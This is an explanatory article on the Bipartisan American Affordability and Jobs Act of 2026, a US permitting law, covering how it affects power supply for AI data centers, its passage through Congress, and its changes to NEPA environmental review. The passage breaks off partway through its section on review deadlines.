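# The Passage of BAAJA, the US Permitting Law of December 2026, and What It Means for AI Data Centers

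## What is BAAJA, and why does a permitting law matter to AI?

On December 1, 2026, the US House of Representatives voted 249 to 176 to pass the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026, or BAAJA. President Donald Trump signed it two days later, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026). BAAJA mainly concerns permitting, the government reviews and approvals that a power line, pipeline, mine or power plant needs before construction. It also sets rules on what data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run AI, pay for the electricity grid.

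The law tightens the deadlines for federal environmental reviews and exempts more projects from them. Opponents generally have 150 days to challenge an approval in court, as the Associated Press reported in MPR News' *House passes bill to speed up permitting reviews for energy and infrastructure* (2026). The law also makes it harder for federal agencies to take back permits they have granted. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the interstate grid, gets more power to issue construction permits for long-distance power lines. It must also write protections for other customers against the costs of very large computing sites. Some oil and gas drilling on nonfederal land no longer needs a federal permit, and renewable, geothermal, hydropower, nuclear and offshore projects get faster procedures, according to the summary of the Senate-passed text in *HR 2347* (2025),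 from the legislation tracker LegiList.

Supporters and opponents agree that BAAJA is a major law. Institute for Progress' *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026), a think tank's guide to the bill as introduced, called it "the most ambitious effort to streamline infrastructure permitting in modern American history." Rep. Jared Huffman, the senior Democrat on the House Natural Resources Committee, called it "the most sweeping rollback of environmental protections in modern history." Views differ more on what it means for AI. Blum's *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (2026) described a major boost to the AI boom. ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026) quoted Sen. Sheldon Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat and one of the bill's four negotiators, who described "a strong, bipartisan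 whack against an industry run amok."

Each description has some basis in the text, because the law tries both to get more power built and to make data centers pay for what they use. But a data center on private land often needs no federal permit, so most of the ways BAAJA can help or hurt AI involve the power plants, transmission lines and pipelines that supply the data center.

### Why AI needs so much electricity

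AI models run on specialized chips, and one of today's chips draws about a kilowatt, a little less than the average American home. Companies train their largest models on tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips at once, then keep large numbers running day and night to answer users. Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat, so a data center needs more power for cooling.

SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee ranked first among operating sites in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026), by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch estimated its IT power, the electricity for computing equipment excluding cooling, at 946 megawatts. A site running at that level all year would use about 8.3 terawatt-hours, as much as nearly 800,000 American homes and roughly the whole output of a large nuclear reactor.

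The grid is not growing fast enough to meet surging demand, according to Canary Media's *Senate permitting bill could greatly expand power lines*. A company can build a data center in a year or two, but a long power line often takes a decade, much of it spent on planning and approvals before construction starts. That gap is the main reason AI companies have come to care about permitting.

### How power reaches a data center

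Large power plants are often far from their customers. Transmission lines, the high-voltage lines on tall steel towers, carry electricity to them. High voltage reduces the energy lost as heat in the wires, which grows with the square of the current. For a given amount of power, ten times the voltage means a tenth of the current and a hundredth of the loss.

Homes get their power from the distribution system, a lower-voltage local network. A data center of several hundred megawatts would overwhelm that network, so it usually connects to the transmission system through its own substation. The utility first studies whether nearby lines and plants can carry the new load, and it may find that it has to replace a transformer or rebuild a stretch of line many miles away. The industry calls a single customer with demand this high a large load. The utility's other customers, the households and businesses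 that pay its regulated prices, are called ratepayers, and much of the politics of data centers concerns how much they should pay for the upgrades.

New power plants also need a connection study, and they wait for it in the interconnection queue. A data center can therefore have to wait both for its own connection and for the plants that would supply it.

Some developers shorten the wait by building a power plant at the data center, usually one that burns natural gas. Engineers call this power "behind the meter" because it never passes through the utility's meter. The plant may need a new pipeline to supply its fuel, and most operators still want a grid connection for backup.

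### Who approves what

No single authority approves a data center together with its power supply. The Federal Power Act of 1935 divides the regulation of electricity between Washington and the states. FERC regulates transmission between states and wholesale sales, such as a power plant's sales to a utility. State utility commissions regulate retail prices, such as those on household bills, and in many states they also decide whether a utility may build a new plant. Most of Texas runs on its own grid, largely outside FERC's authority. The new law works through rules that FERC must write and policies that states may adopt. This is less direct than Energy Secretary Chris Wright's description. He told reporters that under the law a data center developer has "got to develop power to supply it" and bring capital upfront.

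Federal law has made it easier to get approval for an interstate gas pipeline than for an interstate power line. A company that wants to build a natural gas pipeline across several states applies to FERC, whose approval lets the company take land along the route, with compensation, even where a state objects. A company building a power line has generally had to get approval from each state along the route, so one state could stop the project. The exception is a narrow federal backstop that Congress created in 2005. BAAJA expands FERC's permitting power to address this problem. In *The bipartisan permitting bill gets transmission right*, an analysis of the bill as introduced, Lala (2026) judged that the bill's most important effect on the grid was to give FERC "statutory cover" for aggressive action.

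Several other federal agencies hold a piece of the process:

- The Bureau of Land Management and the Forest Service grant rights-of-way across the land they manage.
- The Army Corps of Engineers issues permits to fill federally protected wetlands and streams.
- The Fish and Wildlife Service advises other agencies on whether a project would jeopardize an endangered species.
- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors.

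The data center building is mostly a local matter. A city council, county board or zoning board decides whether a data center may be built on the land, and it can set conditions on noise, water or wall height. On the day of the House vote, MPR News reported that Monticello, Minnesota, had postponed its vote on a very large data center. Nothing in BAAJA's table of contents deals with zoning, so towns like Monticello still make that decision.

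### When a private project needs a federal permit

A developer may be able to build a large data center without approval from any federal agency. Suppose it buys farmland outside a town for a 500-megawatt data center. The county rezones the land, and the utility agrees to a connection on terms that the state commission oversees. The developer adds gas turbines, and a state agency issues the air pollution permit under standards that come largely from the federal Clean Air Act.

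Small changes to the plan bring in the federal government. If the access road fills a protected wetland, the developer needs a permit from the Army Corps. If the new transmission line crosses a national forest, the Forest Service has to grant a right-of-way. Long lines in the western states can hardly avoid federal land, which makes up nearly half the region. A new interstate pipeline for the turbines needs a certificate from FERC. A federal grant or loan can also trigger an environmental review, even if the project would otherwise need no federal approval.

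A permitting law matters most clearly for data centers on federal land, because the agency that manages the land must agree to the use. Rep. Brittany Pettersen, a Colorado Democrat, objected that the bill would clear the way for Trump's plans to put data centers and more drilling on public lands, MPR News reported.

The federal permits that matter most to an AI company are often ones that other organizations need. The AI company can finish its own approvals and still have to wait for a utility to get a right-of-way or a reactor developer to get a license. BAAJA also changes which projects need environmental review, because it excludes some that have only limited federal involvement.

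### What NEPA asks of an agency

That review comes from the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, known as NEPA. It requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions before making them, and to make the study public. For larger projects, agencies must also let the public comment on the study. When several agencies have authority over a project, a lead agency runs the review for all of them.

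NEPA sets the procedure for a review but doesn't dictate the agency's decision. An agency can approve a pipeline that it finds will do serious damage, as long as it has studied and disclosed that damage. Courts have long read the statute this way, and BAAJA writes that reading into law. The U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), the rewritten bill that its sponsors filed on November 7, describes the result of a review as "an informational document" and adds that nothing in NEPA "mandates a particular outcome." Other statutes, such as the Clean Water Act and the Endangered Species Act, do limit what an agency may permit. Reviews under those statutes often run alongside the NEPA study, which is one reason people use "NEPA" loosely for the whole federal process.

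An agency does one of three amounts of work under NEPA, depending on how much harm it expects:

- A categorical exclusion covers a type of action that normally has no significant effect on the environment, such as routine maintenance. The agency checks that the project fits the category and that nothing unusual applies, and then moves on. Most federal actions end here. Either an agency or Congress can create a category.
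- An environmental assessment is a shorter study for cases in which the agency does not yet know whether the effects will be significant. If it concludes that they will not be, it publishes a finding to that effect and the review is over. If it concludes that they will be, it has to prepare the full study.
- An environmental impact statement is that full study. The agency publishes a draft that compares the project with alternatives, takes public comments, answers them in a final version and only then makes its decision.

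A new long-distance line or a large mine usually needs an environmental impact statement, the source of the complaints about delay. The Associated Press reported that the current process "often takes five years or more." That can describe a big, contested project but not NEPA reviews in general, since an agency can apply a categorical exclusion in days or weeks. The level of review can therefore matter more to a developer than any deadline within that level. The Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026), a section-by-section summary for members of Congress, shows that the bill as introduced changed both the test for whether a review is needed and the rules for choosing its level.

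### How the law is organized

The bill had two divisions and seven titles when four senators introduced it on September 30. The Congressional Research Service summary and other guides from October and early November describe that version. The November 7 rewrite kept the seven titles, added two more to the first division, and attached a short third division on an unrelated tax question. LegiList's summary of the Senate-passed text includes nuclear projects and the tax provision, which matches the rewrite.

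The first two divisions correspond to the Senate committees that wrote them. Judging by the headings, only three of the more than eighty sections are mainly about data centers or other computing loads. All three are in the title on electric transmission. One covers ratepayer protection, another covers collecting data about computing loads, and the third creates a Data Center Community Assistance Program.

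Division A, from the Committee on Environment and Public Works, has six titles:

- National Environmental Policy Act: narrows what triggers a review, sets the timetable for reviews and limits lawsuits over them.
- Clean Water Act: narrows the review that states carry out when they certify a project's effect on water quality, and limits the time for decisions on filling wetlands and streams.
- Endangered Species Act: shortens the timetable for consultations about protected species and lets states take over some of that work.
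- Project Certainty: restricts when an agency may revoke or reopen a permit it has already granted, and gives developers remedies in court.
- Nuclear Energy Licensing: updates hearing procedures and deals with deadlines and with the licensing of uranium enrichment plants.
- Other Environmental Matters: covers wildfire emissions and the cleanup of polluted industrial land.

Division B, from the Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, has three:

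- Electric Transmission: covers the permitting and planning of power lines, the queue for new power plants, and data centers.
- Energy Permitting: changes the rules for oil and gas, renewables, geothermal, hydropower, offshore energy and some mining facilities.
- Historic Preservation: limits the types of projects that need a review of their effects on historic places.

Division C is a single section that makes certain damages for sexual acts or contact exempt from federal income tax. This exemption was the original subject of H.R. 2347, the House bill whose text the senators replaced with their own.

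## How did the bill get through Congress?

BAAJA went from introduction to signature in 64 days, but members of Congress had been trying to pass a broad permitting law since 2022. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, and neither party has held 60 seats since early 2010, so a permitting law has to offer something to both. Republicans mostly wanted shorter reviews and fewer lawsuits, while Democrats mostly wanted new power lines, which wind and solar farms depend on. After Trump returned to office in 2025, Democrats also wanted to stop him from canceling permits for clean energy.

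### Three earlier attempts

Sen. Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat, made the first attempt in 2022. To win his vote for the Inflation Reduction Act, their climate and health law, Democratic leaders promised him that Congress would take up permitting. His proposal set timelines for environmental reviews, gave FERC more power to approve interstate power lines and ordered agencies to approve the Mountain Valley Pipeline, a gas pipeline starting in his state. Leaders attached it to a funding bill that Congress had to pass by the end of September. Most Republicans, angry about the deal behind the climate law, refused to support it, and progressives such as Sen. Bernie Sanders objected to its help for fossil fuels. Manchin withdrew the proposal on September 27. In December, the Senate voted 47 to 47 on adding a version to the annual defense bill, short of the 60 votes needed.

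Some of Manchin's proposal became law anyway. In June 2023, as part of a deal to raise the federal debt limit, Congress approved the pipeline and set NEPA deadlines of one year for an environmental assessment and two years for an environmental impact statement. The deal did little for transmission, so Democrats still had a reason to bargain.

Manchin tried again in July 2024, this time with Sen. John Barrasso, a Wyoming Republican. Their Energy Permitting Reform Act paired stronger federal authority over power lines with more oil and gas leasing on federal land and in federal waters. It also had a 150-day limit on lawsuits, the same figure BAAJA uses. The Senate Energy Committee approved the bill 15 to 4, but it never got a floor vote. Rep. Bruce Westerman, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the House Natural Resources Committee, wanted changes to NEPA that the Senate bill lacked, and many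 House Republicans disliked its transmission sections. Talks on a year-end compromise collapsed in December. By then Republicans had won the White House and both chambers, so they had less reason to settle.

Westerman's own bill, the SPEED Act, focused on NEPA and did not address transmission. He sponsored it with Rep. Jared Golden, a Maine Democrat, and the House passed it 221 to 196 on December 18, 2025, with 11 Democrats in favor, according to Axios' *House passes permitting bill, but Senate plans big changes* (2025). Shortly before the vote, Republican Reps. Andy Harris of Maryland and Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey demanded a change to preserve Trump's ability to block offshore wind farms that already had permits. The American Clean Power Association, which represents wind developers, then withdrew its support, according to AM 590 The Answer's *House backs bill to speed permitting reviews*.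 The bill lost much of its Democratic support because of the late change, according to NOTUS's *Trump's Energy Agenda Has Taken Over Congress' Permitting Reform Ambitions*. Republicans held 53 Senate seats and needed at least seven votes from outside their party, so the bill had no realistic chance of passing the Senate.

Sens. Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island, both Democrats, wanted the opposite of the Harris and Van Drew change. Newsday reported that they were pursuing legislation to make it harder for Trump to cancel permits for clean-energy projects. On December 22, four days after the House vote, the Interior Department suspended the leases of five offshore wind projects already under construction, and the two senators broke off their permitting talks with Republicans. They later resumed the talks.

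### The four senators' deal

Heinrich and Whitehouse, the senior Democrats on the Senate's energy and environment committees, negotiated with the Republicans who lead those committees, Mike Lee of Utah and Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia. The four worked on BAAJA in private for more than a year, according to Inquisitr's *House votes 213-210 to advance Trump-backed energy permitting bill* (2026). They introduced it as S. 5653 on September 30, 2026 (Jones, *Senate Permitting Reform Bill Clears Hurdle*, 2026).

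Their bill combined both sides' demands. Republicans got faster reviews, the limit on lawsuits and easier approval for pipelines. Democrats got more federal authority over power lines, rules meant to make data centers pay for grid upgrades and protection for permits already issued. Geman (2026), in *House sends sweeping energy permitting bill to Trump*, described the permit protection as a priority for renewable energy groups and for Democrats upset with the administration's barriers. The SPEED Act had lost those groups' support a year earlier, but the main renewable industry associations supported this bill.

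On November 7, four days after the midterm elections, the sponsors filed a rewritten version, often called the manager's amendment. It included two new titles and the tax section, and it kept the changes to historic-preservation reviews that many tribes wanted removed. Trump endorsed the bill the next day, writing that it would "codify our America First Energy Agenda," according to More Than Just Parks' *The Permitting Bill (BAAJA)*, a tracker run by a public-lands group that opposed the bill.

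The Senate voted on the bill seven times in eleven days, and the House finished its work in two.

| Date | Question | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| November 9 | Senate: end debate on whether to take up the bill | 73–25 |
| November 10 | Senate: take up the bill | 62–21 |
| November 16 | Senate: end debate on the rewritten text | 70–27 |
| November 18 | Senate: waive budget rules | 70–26 |
| November 18 | Senate: adopt the rewritten text | 69–27 |
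| November 18 | Senate: end debate on the bill as a whole | 65–31 |
| November 19 | Senate: pass the bill | 62–33 |
| November 30 | House Rules Committee: send the bill to the floor | 8–5 |
| December 1 | House: open debate (the "rule") | 213–210 |
| December 1 | House: agree to the Senate's text | 249–176 |

Votes to end debate (cloture votes) and votes to waive budget rules need 60 senators, while final passage needs only a simple majority. By the night of November 19 the bill had passed its last 60-vote test, so a senator could vote against it without risk of stopping it. Six Democrats who had voted for cloture on November 16 voted no on passage: Richard Blumenthal, Kirsten Gillibrand, Andy Kim, Jon Ossoff, Jeanne Shaheen and Raphael Warnock. Bommarito Consulting's *BAAJA Passes the Senate, 62–33* (2026), which compares the roll calls, cautions that the change alone does not establish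 a motive. It is still fair to count their November 16 votes as help for the bill.

Forty-seven Republicans, 14 Democrats and Angus King, a Maine independent, voted to pass the bill. Thirty Democrats, Sanders, and Republicans Josh Hawley of Missouri and Mike Rounds of South Dakota voted no. Five senators did not vote.

Some opponents wanted a different permitting bill. Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat who had helped write parts of BAAJA, said the historic-preservation changes undermined tribal sovereignty and consultation. Warnock, of Georgia, raised concerns about air and water safeguards and local input on data centers, and said Congress could negotiate a better bill the following year. Oregon's Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Jeff Merkley, objected over public lands. Hawley said power lines threatened farmers' land and that the bill favored data centers and industry over farmers.

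Hawley and Warnock also complained that they had no chance to change the text. On November 19, according to Bommarito Consulting, other senators objected to a proposed agreement on amendment votes and to a late package of changes from the bill's managers. Such agreements need unanimous consent, so a single senator can block one.

### Why the text traveled inside a tax bill

The Senate took up H.R. 2347 and replaced its text with BAAJA, rather than passing S. 5653. Rep. Lloyd Smucker, a Pennsylvania Republican, had introduced H.R. 2347 in March 2025 with Rep. Gwen Moore, a Wisconsin Democrat. As introduced, it dealt with money that people receive in lawsuits over sexual abuse.

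Federal tax law generally exempts damages for physical injury but taxes damages for emotional distress, so an abuse survivor with no medical record of an injury can owe income tax on a settlement. Smucker's bill exempted the money with or without medical records or observable injuries. The House passed it on April 27, 2026, according to LegiList, and BAAJA keeps the exemption.

Congress often uses one bill to carry another in this way. Both chambers have to pass the same text before a bill can go to the president. Because the House had already passed H.R. 2347, it needed only a single vote to agree to the Senate's changes, and no House committee had to consider the bill again. House leaders could also have brought S. 5653 straight to the floor, so speed is probably not the whole explanation. The Constitution requires bills that raise revenue to begin in the House, and the House regularly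 sends back Senate bills that break this rule. Using a tax bill that started in the House avoids that objection, which an energy bill of more than eighty sections could easily face.

Opponents objected to the substitution. *The BAAJA Hides a Massive Permitting Overhaul Inside a Survivors Bill* (Branham and colleagues, 2026), published in the Substack newsletter The Politics Chicks, urged readers to call their representatives and ask for a no vote. The procedure did make the bill harder to follow, since anyone who looked up H.R. 2347 in October would have found a short tax bill. But "hides" is too strong, because the sponsors had published the permitting text under its own name on September 30, and the Congressional Research Service described it section by section two weeks before the Senate passed it.

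### The close vote in the House

The House passed the bill 249 to 176, but it nearly rejected the rule, the resolution that sets the terms of debate. The House Rules Committee, which writes these resolutions, approved this one 8 to 5 on November 30. Neenan (2026) reported in *Senate Permitting Package Teed Up for House Floor Vote* that one Republican, Chip Roy of Texas, joined the Democrats in voting against it. Democrats on the committee offered amendments on environmental protections and tribal consultation, and the majority voted down each of them. Any amendment would have sent the bill back to the Senate with little time left.

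House members usually vote with their party on a rule, even when they disagree with it about the bill. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, asked his members to oppose the rule, so Speaker Mike Johnson needed nearly all the votes to come from Republicans. He needed some Republicans who had just lost their seats to return to Washington, and he had to postpone one procedural vote when more than a dozen Republicans did not appear. He told reporters that he had used "every force of nature that I can" to get members to show up.

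On December 1 the House adopted the rule, 213 to 210. Golden was the only Democrat in favor, and Victoria Spartz of Indiana was the only Republican against. Six Republicans and four Democrats did not vote. If the four Democrats had voted no and nothing else had changed, the rule would have failed 213 to 214. Inquisitr reported that Democrats who supported the bill had talked openly about abstaining, but it is unclear whether any of them stayed away to help it.

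Johnson could also have asked the House to suspend its rules and skip this step, but the bill would then have needed two-thirds of the members voting to pass. With 425 members voting, that is 284 votes, 35 more than BAAJA received.

Westerman, whose SPEED Act had stalled in the Senate, made the motion to accept the Senate's text. Members debated until 4:24 that afternoon and voted soon afterward. The parties divided as follows, according to Geman and to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* (2026):

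| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 202 | 11 |
| Democrats | 46 | 165 |
| Independent | 1 | 0 |

The bill would have failed in the House, 203 to 222, if the 46 Democrats who supported it had voted no. That was more than four times the number of Democrats who had backed the SPEED Act, but only about a fifth of the Democrats who voted. The 46 included two former party leaders, James Clyburn of South Carolina and Steny Hoyer of Maryland (Chastain, 2026, *House Passes Permitting Reform Bill With 46 Democrats Joining Republicans*).

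Trump signed the bill at the Interior Department on December 3.

### Reasons for and against

*Senate Advances Permitting Overhaul But Roadblocks Loom* (Lavelle and Gearino, 2026) described Democrats as divided over whether the bill favored clean energy or fossil fuels. The bill speeds up both, so which gains more depends partly on which projects are waiting for permits and partly on how the administration treats them.

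Heinrich and Whitehouse's main argument for the bill was that it would make clean-energy permits hard for a president to cancel. Whitehouse also presented the bill as a check on the data center industry. Rep. Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, gave similar reasons for voting yes. He said the bill would require data center operators to pay for extra electricity capacity and make clean energy projects easier to build. Other Democratic supporters cited analyses that predicted lower emissions and lower electricity prices.

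In a statement before the final vote, the House Democratic leadership said the bill "guts the National Environmental Policy Act, undermines tribal sovereignty, eliminates judicial review," and does not guarantee that the administration will follow through on low-carbon projects. Some of that is campaign language, since people can still sue within the general 150-day limit, though only if they commented during the public comment period. Jeffries more accurately complained that the bill cut the time to sue "from five years" to 150 days, though the general deadline for suing a federal agency is six years. Huffman accepted that agencies could approve projects faster, but argued that Congress could achieve this "without denying Americans a say in what gets built in their communities."

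Republican criticism was mostly about transmission. When FERC can approve a line that a state has not approved, the company building it may be able to take land from owners who refuse to sell. Hawley voted no for this reason, and some House Republicans worried that the provisions would trample landowners' rights. Rep. Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, who chairs the House committee responsible for energy, told the Rules Committee that one provision "puts us on a path toward federalizing our grid." He supported the bill anyway and called it a compromise, and most Republicans also supported it. Transmission sections had helped sink the 2024 bill, but this one lost at most 11 House Republican votes over them.

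Outside Congress, the bill drew support from groups that are usually on opposite sides. The American Petroleum Institute and the American Gas Association supported it alongside renewable energy companies. So did the AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of labor unions, and many industrial unions. Internet providers supported it because it exempts some broadband construction from environmental review. Their trade association, USTelecom, organized a letter to the House with more than 50 signatories.

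Most large environmental groups opposed the bill, including the League of Conservation Voters, which has close ties to the Democratic Party. They feared that weaker safeguards would make it easier to build gas pipelines and other fossil fuel projects. The NAACP and many Indigenous groups also opposed the bill. Wesley Furlong, a lawyer at the Native American Rights Fund, said it would change the federal government's relationship with tribes "in a really negative way." More than 100 scholars sent congressional leaders a letter listing the provisions they considered most harmful.

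### The dispute over timing

Democrats won control of the next Congress on November 3, but the old Congress could still pass bills until January 3, when any unfinished ones would die. Trump signed BAAJA "just weeks before control of Congress changes hands," according to CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* (2026). The House members who voted on it included some who had lost their elections, and the outgoing Republican majority set the terms of debate.

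Greg Werkheiser, whose law firm led one of the campaigns against the bill, said supporters introduced it just before the election because they knew it would not get the attention it deserved. Rep. Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat on the Rules Committee, called it "a slap in the face to this institution" that the House had to accept or reject a long and complicated bill without its usual hearings and markups, the sessions in which committees amend a bill.

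Xan Fishman of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, replied that the bill built on years of congressional work on permitting. That is true of its main ideas. The 150-day limit, the NEPA changes and the stronger federal role in transmission had all appeared in earlier bills, some of which had gone through committee. It is less true of the text itself. The Senate skipped committee markup, held no hearings on the bill and published no committee reports, and the House passed the Senate's version unchanged. Members had about two months to consider the bill and about three weeks to consider the final version.

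It is harder to say whether waiting would have produced a better bill. A Democratic Congress could have held hearings and rewritten the sections on tribes and lawsuits, as Warnock hoped, but the bill would still have needed Trump's signature and some Republican votes in the Senate. Democratic supporters also had a reason to act in December because renewable developers wanted protection for their permits soon, and a new round of talks could have taken as long as the last one.

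### The campaign over data centers

Data centers became the best-known argument against the bill, though it barely mentions them. Within hours of the bill's release, opponents were planning to link it to data centers in their messaging, according to Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026). Heatmap based this on a transcript leaked to Punchbowl News, which covers Congress.

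The choice made political sense. In Heatmap's polling, 71 percent of Americans said they would oppose a data center near their home, up from 42 percent a year earlier. Local fights had spread to hundreds of towns, and anger about data centers and electricity prices had helped Democrats win in November. NEPA is much harder to explain to voters. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, warned that BAAJA would "fast-track the dirty data center buildout," and Huffman argued that the bill was really about data centers and the energy infrastructure that powers them.

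Supporters responded by appealing to the same public anger. They said the bill would force data centers to protect other customers from higher utility bills, a policy many winning Democrats had just campaigned on. The White House went further and called the bill "the single most powerful accountability measure imposed upon data centers in American history." Some supporters claimed the bill would not help data centers at all.

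Heatmap rejected that last claim, but it also denied that the bill was purely a gift to the industry. Huffman's version has a similar problem, because most of the bill's sections would affect pipelines, mines and power lines even if nobody were building AI. But he was right that AI's demand for electricity had made Congress more willing to act.

The campaign did not stop the bill, and it may have made the data center rules more valuable to the Democrats who voted for it. Auchincloss could tell Massachusetts voters that he had made the industry pay. Warnock, who voted no, could present his vote to Georgians as a defense of local input on data centers.

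## How does the law change environmental review?

BAAJA keeps NEPA's three levels of review, but fewer projects will need a detailed study, and agencies will have less to consider in the studies they still do. The law also changes the Clean Water Act, the Endangered Species Act and the National Historic Preservation Act.

More than 120 legal scholars signed a letter to House leaders on November 24 opposing the bill, according to *From Data Centers to Silencing Community Voices* (Gumm, 2026). The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy and research group, organized the effort. Their letter, *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (Camacho, Glicksman, Andreen et al., 2026), lists twelve provisions the scholars wanted removed. Seven deal with how agencies carry out these four laws, and most of the others concern lawsuits and permits. The office of Heinrich, one of the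 bill's sponsors, had promised faster building "while protecting important environmental review and historic preservation processes" in *Heinrich Outlines How Bipartisan American Affordability & Jobs Act Will Deliver*, a September 30 fact sheet from the U.S. Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources.

### NEPA before BAAJA

Congress, the Supreme Court and the White House had all changed NEPA in the three and a half years before BAAJA. The debt-limit deal of June 2023 set deadlines, limited most environmental impact statements to 150 pages plus appendices, and required agencies to study "reasonably foreseeable" effects. It also let developers write their own studies under an agency's supervision and let agencies use one another's categorical exclusions. House Natural Resources Committee Democrats (2023) objected that the deal put many of the first Trump administration's NEPA regulations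 into law.

The Supreme Court narrowed NEPA further in May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The case concerned an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. An appeals court had canceled the railway's approval, partly because it found too little in the environmental study about the drilling that would supply the oil and the refineries that would receive it. All eight justices who took part voted to reverse that ruling. *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (Bookbinder, 2026), a lawyer's memo against the bill, explains that the agency did not have to study the drilling or refining, and that courts must give "substantial deference" to an agency's choices about what to study and in how much detail. An agency reviewing a power line to a data center could probably now leave out the data center if another company is building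 it as a separate project.

Since 1978, the White House Council on Environmental Quality had set the rules for how every federal agency carried out NEPA. In November 2024, a panel of appeals judges concluded that the council had never had the power to issue binding rules, and in early 2025 the council withdrew them. Each agency then wrote its own procedures. The Interior Department, for example, stopped requiring its bureaus to publish draft impact statements for public comment.

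BAAJA partly reverses that last change. The Institute for Progress says one of the bill's aims is to write public comment into the statute, and the Congressional Research Service reported that the council would have to promote standard procedures across agencies. BAAJA may therefore give people more opportunity to participate than they had in 2025, though less than they had in 2022.

### Which projects need a review

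NEPA applies only to a "major federal action." Since 2023 the term has excluded projects with little federal money or involvement if the agency cannot control the outcome. BAAJA adds to these exclusions, according to the Congressional Research Service's summary of the bill as introduced. The November 7 rewrite kept all ten sections on NEPA procedure and lawsuits but may have changed their details.

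The most disputed exemption covers work on existing gas pipelines. In the *Scientist Letter on BAAJA* (2026), climate researchers objected that companies could replace, upgrade or rebuild gas facilities without environmental review. The exemption includes looping (laying a second pipe beside the first) and compression (adding engines that push more gas through), and some of these projects are large. The scholars also listed the exemption among their twelve provisions.

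The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that supported the bill, defended the change in *BAAJA Blast Part 2* (2026). It argued that the original pipelines had already gone through NEPA review, so a second review of the same corridor would add little. It defended an exclusion for reconductoring, the replacement of a power line's wires with better ones, on the same grounds.

The argument is stronger for power lines than for pipelines. A crew can restring a power line on its existing towers with little digging, while a second pipe requires another trench, and the extra gas adds emissions that the first review did not cover. A new compressor station still needs an air pollution permit, but people living nearby lose the review process through which they would have learned about the whole project. This matters for data centers with their own gas turbines, because expanding a nearby pipeline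 may be the quickest way to supply them.

### Who runs the review, and at what level

When a project needs approval from several agencies, they choose one of themselves as the lead agency. The 2023 amendments required them to consider which agency has the most involvement, the power to approve the project and the relevant expertise. If they cannot agree within 45 days, an affected developer or state can ask the Council on Environmental Quality to choose.

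Under BAAJA, the lead agency's decision about the level of review binds the other agencies. If the Bureau of Land Management leads the review of a power line and decides that an environmental assessment is enough, the Army Corps of Engineers, which issues the wetland permit, could not insist on a full impact statement. This prevents two agencies from reviewing one project at different levels. It also means that the agency with the most expertise in wetlands might not be the one that decides how closely to study them.

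BAAJA also lets agencies apply two or more categorical exclusions to the same project. Agencies usually write these exclusions for narrow activities, such as maintaining a road or installing a small substation, so a project with several parts may not fit any single one. Agencies cannot combine overlapping exclusions that depend on limits on size, acreage or cost, which should stop them from covering a 30-acre project with two 15-acre exclusions.

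Camacho and colleagues called this approach "review by exception." Its weakness is that an agency has found only that each type of action is normally harmless, and nobody has to make that finding for the combination. A road, a substation and a short line might each do little damage alone and a lot together in the same valley. But if a project's parts really are routine, the alternative is months of work on an assessment that will probably find nothing.

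An agency may also skip its own NEPA document if a state, a tribe or another federal program has done a "functionally equivalent" review. This could remove duplication in California, which has a demanding environmental review law, but fewer than half the states have a general law of that kind. Bookbinder complained that the bill set no requirements for the adequacy of the state or tribal review. The equivalence test is a requirement of sorts, but a weak one if the lead agency applies it generously, because the other agencies then have to accept the result.

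One change can lengthen review by letting a developer ask for a full impact statement where the agency would have prepared only an assessment. Opponents often challenge an assessment's finding of no significant harm in court, so a developer that expects a lawsuit may prefer to concede significant harm and have the agency study it.

### What the review covers

Whoever defines a project's purpose decides which alternatives the agency compares it with. If the purpose is "more power for this county," the agency might compare a new line with batteries or better wires, but if the purpose is "a 500-kilovolt line to this site," the agency can compare only routes. This is why the scholars objected to "letting developers define the question."

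BAAJA also writes into statute the deference standard the Supreme Court set in *Seven County*, so a later Court could not easily reverse it. This changes little for now, since courts already have to follow that decision.

A bigger change is that agencies do not have to consider scientific or technical research that comes out after they announce a review. The November 7 rewrite left this provision unchanged, according to Bookbinder's second memo, *The Managers' Amendment to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026). He pointed out that an agency could ignore such a study even if someone submitted it before the comment deadline, and he saw "no rationale" for the provision except to limit unfavorable information about a project.

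Another rationale for the provision is that a late study can force an agency to redo work that it has nearly finished, and opponents know this. Agencies also remain free to consider new research, but the ones most likely to ignore a study are those that would find it inconvenient. Earthjustice's *Guide to the Impacts of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) praised the bill's grid provisions and accepted that more speed could help build needed infrastructure, but it objected to freezing federal analysis "in time." The objection is especially strong for data centers because research on their noise, water use and turbine emissions is recent and growing quickly.

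### Deadlines, and what happens when an agency misses one

Under the 2023 amendments, an agency could extend the one-year and two-year limits after consulting the developer. If the agency missed a deadline, the developer could ask a court to set a new one. BAAJA adds deadlines for the steps leading to the final study and the permit decision, and the developer can enforce those in court too.

The bill as introduced also penalized officials for missed deadlines, according to Bookbinder. Senior career officials with a substantive role in the review would have to spend at least half their workweek fixing the failure. The agency head could not travel more than 25 miles from the office on official business until the agency had published the review and issued every outstanding authorization. Only the secretary of defense was exempt. Bookbinder called the penalties "somewhat bizarre" and questioned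 whether they were constitutional.

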